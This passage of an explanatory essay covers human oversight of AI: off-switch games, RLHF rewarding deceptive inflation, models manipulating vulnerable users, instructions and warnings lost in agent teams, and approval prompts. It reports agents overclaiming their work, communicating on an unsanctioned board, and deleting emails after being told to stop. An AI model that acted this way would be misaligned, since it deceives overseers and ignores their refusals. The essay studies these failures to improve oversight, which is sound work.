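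Often each side knows something that the other does not. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
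| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person doesn't know which type of code they are being asked to approve. They refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. This plan is worth an average of 1 across all four combinations.

In the best plan, which is worth 1.75 on average, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person gives the same answers as before, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth +3. If the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2.

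Smaller improvements in the person's information can make the machine wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. A person who sees the whole number can approve one type of code on version 1.1 and refuse it on version 1.0, where it would cause a crash. But this works only if every request concerns that type of code, so the assistant runs the other type without asking.

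Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the machine can make three observations. If it can't send messages, it should always wait. If it can send one of two messages, the best plan may be to use them for the two observations where the person's answer matters most, and to act without asking after the third. The payoffs in the published proof leave this plan tied with one that always waits, but slightly different payoffs break the tie. Extra messages never reduce the best achievable payoff, but a designer who adds a simple status light can't assume that the machine will defer more often.

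These results assume that the machine and the person have the same payoffs and know the rules, that the person is rational, that asking does not itself lower the payoff, and that there is only one decision. The results also describe the best possible plans, which a trained system may not find. Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs may leave out some of what the person cares about, so the plan with the highest payoff is not always desirable.

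### A warning that the operator would ignore

Asking the supervisor usually takes time, and they may not act on the request. Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human oversight, without assuming that the machine is uncertain about what the person wants. Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information on both sides, in that only the person knows their own priorities and only the machine knows whether its plan is sound. In a contextual bandit, an action in one round does not change the physical situation in the next.

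In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't see this. The grasp is worth −840 to the operator if the bracket is failing and +430 if it is sound. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, and so expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. The operator would therefore let the robot continue if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead with the dangerous grasp without asking.

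The result changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then raises the operator's estimate from 30% to 100%, and the operator stops the grasp. The robot assigns only a 50% probability to this operator minding such accidents, but when there is a hazard, asking is still worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Without this understanding, the operator would intervene only if they already put the chance of a hazard above 34%.

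A robot's requests are informative only if it doesn't also make them in safe situations. Similarly, the alarm tone at Nogales was uninformative because every fault set it off.

If the situation recurs, the operator can learn from the accidents. The robot can also ask even when it expects the operator to ignore the request. It incurs a penalty for asking and doesn't prevent the first accident, but the operator takes later requests seriously. Tong proves that asking in this way can be better than never asking, but the best long-term plan is still unknown.

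The failure arises partly because the game lets the robot only act or ask, while a real robot that detected a failing bracket could cancel its own plan. Tong also assumes that the robot and the operator have the same goal, and the exact threshold applies only to a case with two types of operator and two types of plan.

### Do ratings teach the right goal?

Developers try to give AI systems the right goals partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare examples of a model's behaviour, and training makes the model behave more like the examples they prefer. But raters may see only part of the behaviour, such as the final answer without the web pages the model read or the commands it ran.

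Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, showed that this kind of training rewards looking good to the rater. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can add a command that hides error messages, while the rater sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention a program, either the installation failed and the assistant hid the error, or the assistant never tried to install it. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one with a visible error, so the assistant learns to hide its failures, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation."

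A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. One program prints no message when it installs successfully, so the rater suspects that the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant then learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification," which means giving up real value to make a better impression.

When training selects a behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse, the raters must be overestimating it more than they do the best behaviour, underestimating it less, or both. This follows because a behaviour's apparent value minus its true value equals the raters' average overestimate minus their average underestimate. Suppose the best behaviour is worth 10 but looks worth 9, while the selected behaviour is worth 7 but looks worth 12. The difference between apparent and true value rises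 from −1 to +5. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters whose choices follow their beliefs in a regular, if noisy, way.

Training can take into account what raters don't see. In four small simulated tests, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while a version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But real raters' beliefs are hard to measure. Even if they were known perfectly, the goal could still be ambiguous, because two outcomes that look identical to the rater get the same rating.

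### What later experiments found

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects people's judgments of a model's work. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. Both groups approved more of the model's work after RLHF, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, although it was hardly more accurate. The rate at which they approved wrong work rose by 24 points for the answers and 18 for the programs.

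In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious flaws in this experiment. The software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have answered about 86% of the questions from the text it received. The program that stood in for human raters during training never received the passages. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign of the model gaming its ratings.

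The critics checked only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. When they shortened the text again and kept the newer model, the model learned little, but the gaming did not return. A partial view therefore doesn't always produce misleading behaviour. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in normal training.

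*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found clearer evidence with simulated users, whom models learned to manipulate for good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else. A supervisor who read 50 random conversations from such a model would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

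Giving the monitor a fuller view can help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced deception by training agents against a monitor that read the whole record of their actions (*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*).

### Why defer when it costs something?

In the pump example, always deferring loses 2 per occasion if the robot is accurate and shares the supervisor's goal. The supervisor can't easily confirm either condition, because checking the robot's judgement requires information the supervisor lacks. An accurate robot, an overconfident one and one whose only goal is to restart the pump could all report that the pipe is sound. Such reports are weak evidence, since Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that 80% of incomplete file reviews by AI agents misled the reader about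 what the agent had covered.

The supervisor therefore needs one rule for all the robots that look alike. Let *p* be the probability that a robot is accurate and shares the supervisor's goal, and suppose that any other robot restarts the pump every time. Letting robots override the supervisor is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive if *p* is above one-third. If restarting with a cracked pipe meant a loss of 600 instead of 6, *p* would have to be above 99.3%. Deferring gives up the benefit of good overrides to avoid the harm from bad ones, so the case for it is strongest when a mistake would be disastrous.

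Tests can show that a machine is accurate, but more harmful mistakes require many more tests:

| Loss from acting in the bad situation | Error rate must be below | Tests needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 6 |
| 60 | 6.3% | 47 |
| 600 | 0.7% | 451 |

A machine with an error rate at the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing that many tests. Even a perfect record is useful only if the machine behaves the same way outside the tests, which is doubtful if its goals differ from the supervisor's.

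It is often better to make the machine's information easy to check. The robot could send a picture of the pipe, or the supervisor could install a separate pressure sensor. The supervisor could then approve good restarts, and the robot could defer with little harm.

The machine should also be free to stop itself. If the pump robot detects a crack, it should cancel the restart even if the supervisor has approved it. A false alarm then loses at most 4, while overriding an order to stop could lose 6 or far more. Junior sailors on aircraft carriers can similarly call off a landing but can't force one to go ahead.

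The rule works less well when stopping is dangerous. In the games, switching off is a safe choice with a payoff of 0, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that waited for permission to brake could hit someone. It is reasonable to let a machine act without asking if the action is narrow, testers have measured how often it goes wrong, and waiting would probably cause more harm.

In the original off-switch game, the machine no longer has a reason to defer once it is certain what the person wants. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does not rely on the machine being uncertain. It ranks safety values, including deference, above success at the task, and proves that a machine with these values would accept correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. Developers would still have to train a real system to have these values. *The Veto Variable*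 (2026) considers it plausible that rewarding deference, and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown, would make deference stable, but the training might not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

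## Do AI agents that work through other agents raise the same problems?

The off-switch game has one machine and one person, but software agents often work in teams. Typically, a person gives a goal to a lead agent, which divides the work into tasks, assigns each one to another agent, and returns a summary of the results. All the agents may run on the same language model, but each has its own context, the text the model can draw on when it chooses its next step. One agent can learn what another has found only through a message or a shared file. The lead agent therefore relays the person's instructions to the other agents and their reports back to the person.

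### One request, three losses

Suppose a manager asks a lead agent to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for five years. The manager tells it to keep any account involved in a legal dispute and to get approval for the list before deleting anything. The lead agent has agent A list the unused accounts, agent B write and run the deletion program, and agent C test the program on a copy of the database.

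First, the lead agent may fail to pass on part of an instruction. Suppose it tells A to list accounts unused for five years but leaves out the manager's condition about legal disputes. A returns 4,000 accounts, exactly as asked, and 30 of them are in dispute. The manager remembers stating the condition and has no reason to think A never received it. Similarly, in 2017 the crew of a Reaper believed the aircraft had their new contingency plan when it still had the old one.

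A permission can also become broader as agents pass it on. The manager allowed deletion only after approving the list, but the lead agent gives B a password that works at any time. The 2016 crash in Nevada began in a similar way, when a pilot changed one item in a menu and the control station sent every value in the menu.

Finally, a warning can get lost in the chain. C reports that the program works but that 30 of the accounts contain letters from lawyers. The lead agent reports only that all tests passed, and B runs the program. In Uruzgan, too, the analysts typed that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking the troops, but nobody told the air controller.

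People piloted the Reapers remotely and made all the decisions in Uruzgan, so the similarity is in the relays, not the machines. Agents A, B and C followed their instructions, and only the lead agent departed from the manager's. Checking the work of A, B and C against their own tasks would not reveal the mistake, so somebody has to compare the final list with the manager's original conditions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, the "cumulative authorization failure," in which an action that looks acceptable by itself completes something the user has forbidden.

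### What developers watch

People rarely watch agents closely enough to catch such a loss as it happens. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 12 used agents every day. The developers seldom monitored an agent in real time, and those who did mostly skimmed its log. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Intervening didn't work well either. One developer found that a corrected agent would not get back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

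They did most of their supervision before or after the agent worked. Beforehand, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and drafted a plan with the agent. They also split large jobs into small pieces, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agent work. Afterwards, they reviewed the result more or less thoroughly depending on the job. One approved every line of code for a serious product, while another let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

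The developers also took four shortcuts when reviewing:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary ways of coping with too much to read. That is fair, but the last one removes the check where the developer is least able to spot a mistake. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

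Seventeen heavy users, mostly from one company, are not enough to establish how common these habits are. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and longer tasks leave more to review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. They too found that people understood agents mainly through the outputs, changes and logs they could see, and were less sure what happened out of view.

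### Finding the decision that matters

A complete log may contain the missing warning, but the supervisor has to find it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI monitors could identify decisions that a person should check and point to the evidence.

In an experiment relevant to the developers' trust in passing tests, the researchers took 100 software projects and changed five documented behaviours in each, choosing only changes that the existing tests did not detect. One changed program, for example, accepted answers with a similar meaning when it should have accepted only exact matches. Eight AI models then looked for the changes. Even the best score for explaining them was 0.73 out of 1.

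Another test used 100 real coding sessions, which the researchers cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor had to identify that decision from the earlier record. With the ordinary record, the models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions.

Sun and colleagues also built a tool that groups the record into what the user requested, what the agent did and how it responded, with links to the original entries. The tool doesn't use a language model, so it can't invent an entry. All eight models did better on this measure with the tool, scoring between 37% and 61%. Longer sessions remained harder. Without the tool, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions but only 42% on the longest third, where the tool raised their average by about 11 points.

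The researchers also added the tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In each task, Codex disclosed a serious problem, such as test data leaking into training, that it had not disclosed without the tool. Five chosen cases are only an illustration, and the main tests measured AI monitors, not people. The session test also leaves out any bad decision that no user noticed. Still, the results suggest that showing a supervisor the relevant part of the log works better than giving them the whole log.

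### When every agent has its own task

If people can't follow all the work, the agents might check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. Each team had a manager agent and eight coding agents, and the coding agents could not message one another.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Nobody could do both, because catching that many cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

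Teams of agents usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only one and five points for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So a supervisor can't predict a team's behavior from a single agent's, or from the same team's record on another task.

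The researchers attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Another model read the records and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but four points higher once the analysis adjusted for these three behaviours, which accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task they accounted for 16%, which was not statistically significant.

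The 84% is an association, because the researchers assigned the team structures but not the behaviours. The model that labelled the records also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The pattern resembles human social loafing, but the cause may be different. A coding agent that left another agent's module alone was following its instructions, and nobody had told it to look after the whole program.

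The researchers tried giving each coder reviewers, having coders review one another, and having the manager review their work. None of these obvious remedies consistently closed the gap, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, did not consistently close it either.

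Naming a safety lead worked better. This was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the safety of the finished program and authority to change any file. The researchers also had the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and share it with every coder. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
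|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead made teams more likely to test the program and fix the problems they found. The document hardly affected testing but seems to have made each coder more cautious. In the account-deletion example, all three agents could have learned about the legal disputes from such a document, and a lead could have acted on C's warning.

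Naming a lead had almost no effect by itself in the news task, so an organisation should not rely on the title. A higher safety score also meant treating more patients at greater cost, or recommending less popular articles. The study covered only Anthropic's models. Still, its main lesson, like that of Kunduz and the Black Hawk shootdown, is that a checker needs a specific duty, a view of the whole result and the power to change it.

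Designers can assign such duties only if they know how the agents are connected, and they may not know. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another on an unsanctioned message board.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In some ways software is much easier to supervise than an aircraft. A computer can record every message and command, whereas nobody recorded the backup crew's throttle settings in 2015. An operator can usually pause an agent without causing an accident, and can try a risky step on a copy of the data first. Researchers can also copy the agents and repeat a test. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each team structure about 30 times with each model, but nobody could repeat the Uruzgan operation with a different relay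 to see whether the warning got through.

These advantages exist only if somebody builds them in. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Thirty-seven clearly described how the system records its actions, but only six showed where a person or rule could stop it, four described independent checks of the result, and two explained how to recover from a mistake. Developers may have unpublished controls. If a system keeps a log but cannot be stopped partway, the log helps investigators more than supervisors. Pausing an agent also won't recall an email it has already sent.

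Speed is a bigger problem for software than for aircraft. If each agent in a team of nine acts every five seconds, the team takes 108 actions a minute. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people typically took 33 seconds to judge one request when the evidence was well organised. At that rate, one person would need about an hour to review a minute of the team's work.

An agent's next step is also harder to predict. A crew can look up a Reaper's contingency plan if they know which plan is loaded. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes systems that follow a policy fixed in advance from agents that decide what to do as they go. If an agent can't reach its supervisor, there may be no stored plan to consult unless its designers have told it to stop in that case.

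Finally, unlike a Reaper, an AI agent often writes the report on its own work. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the same system may act, explain the action and declare it successful. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore recommend checking success with evidence from outside the model's own account. For the deleted accounts, that means comparing the database before and after the deletion instead of asking the lead agent whether it succeeded.

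### Can a person refuse in time?

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. This deals with the problem of speed, at least in theory, because the agent waits for an answer and does not act without one. A person has more time to refuse than with a 30-second veto window.

The information given to the person approving an action is often much worse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports, notes that a short command can run a script whose contents the user never sees. The manager in the example might see only a request to run a cleanup program.

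Hossain and colleagues measured how much better information helps. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
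| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of organising it is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts could plausibly range from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, as it might in a chain of agents, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

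These volunteers also had good reason to be suspicious, since half of the requests were bad. In ordinary work nearly all requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, though 97% may deserve approval. In a more worrying test with planted dangers, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, according to Hyrax, a software site that summarised Anthropic's data. Their success rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, while an automated classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic used its data to justify making automated review the default, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

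Fatigue is probably not the only cause. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since most people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third also let it read private messages.

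Another group first set a rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They saw fewer prompts than the first group but approved a larger share, so reducing the number of prompts may not be enough.

A refusal must also take effect. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting." The agent started deleting emails anyway and continued when told to stop. The software that executes the agent's commands has to enforce the refusal, because the agent may ignore it. Even then, the agent might try to get the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. When agents work in a team, designers also have to decide whether an agent's request goes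 to the person or to the lead agent, which might approve it without telling anyone.

Approval prompts therefore usually give a person time to refuse, but often don't show why they should. They are most useful when they appear just before a step that is hard to reverse and show its effect beside the original instruction. The manager needs only one such prompt, showing that the program will delete 4,000 accounts, 30 of which are in legal disputes. Those numbers should come from the company's records rather than the agents' summary.
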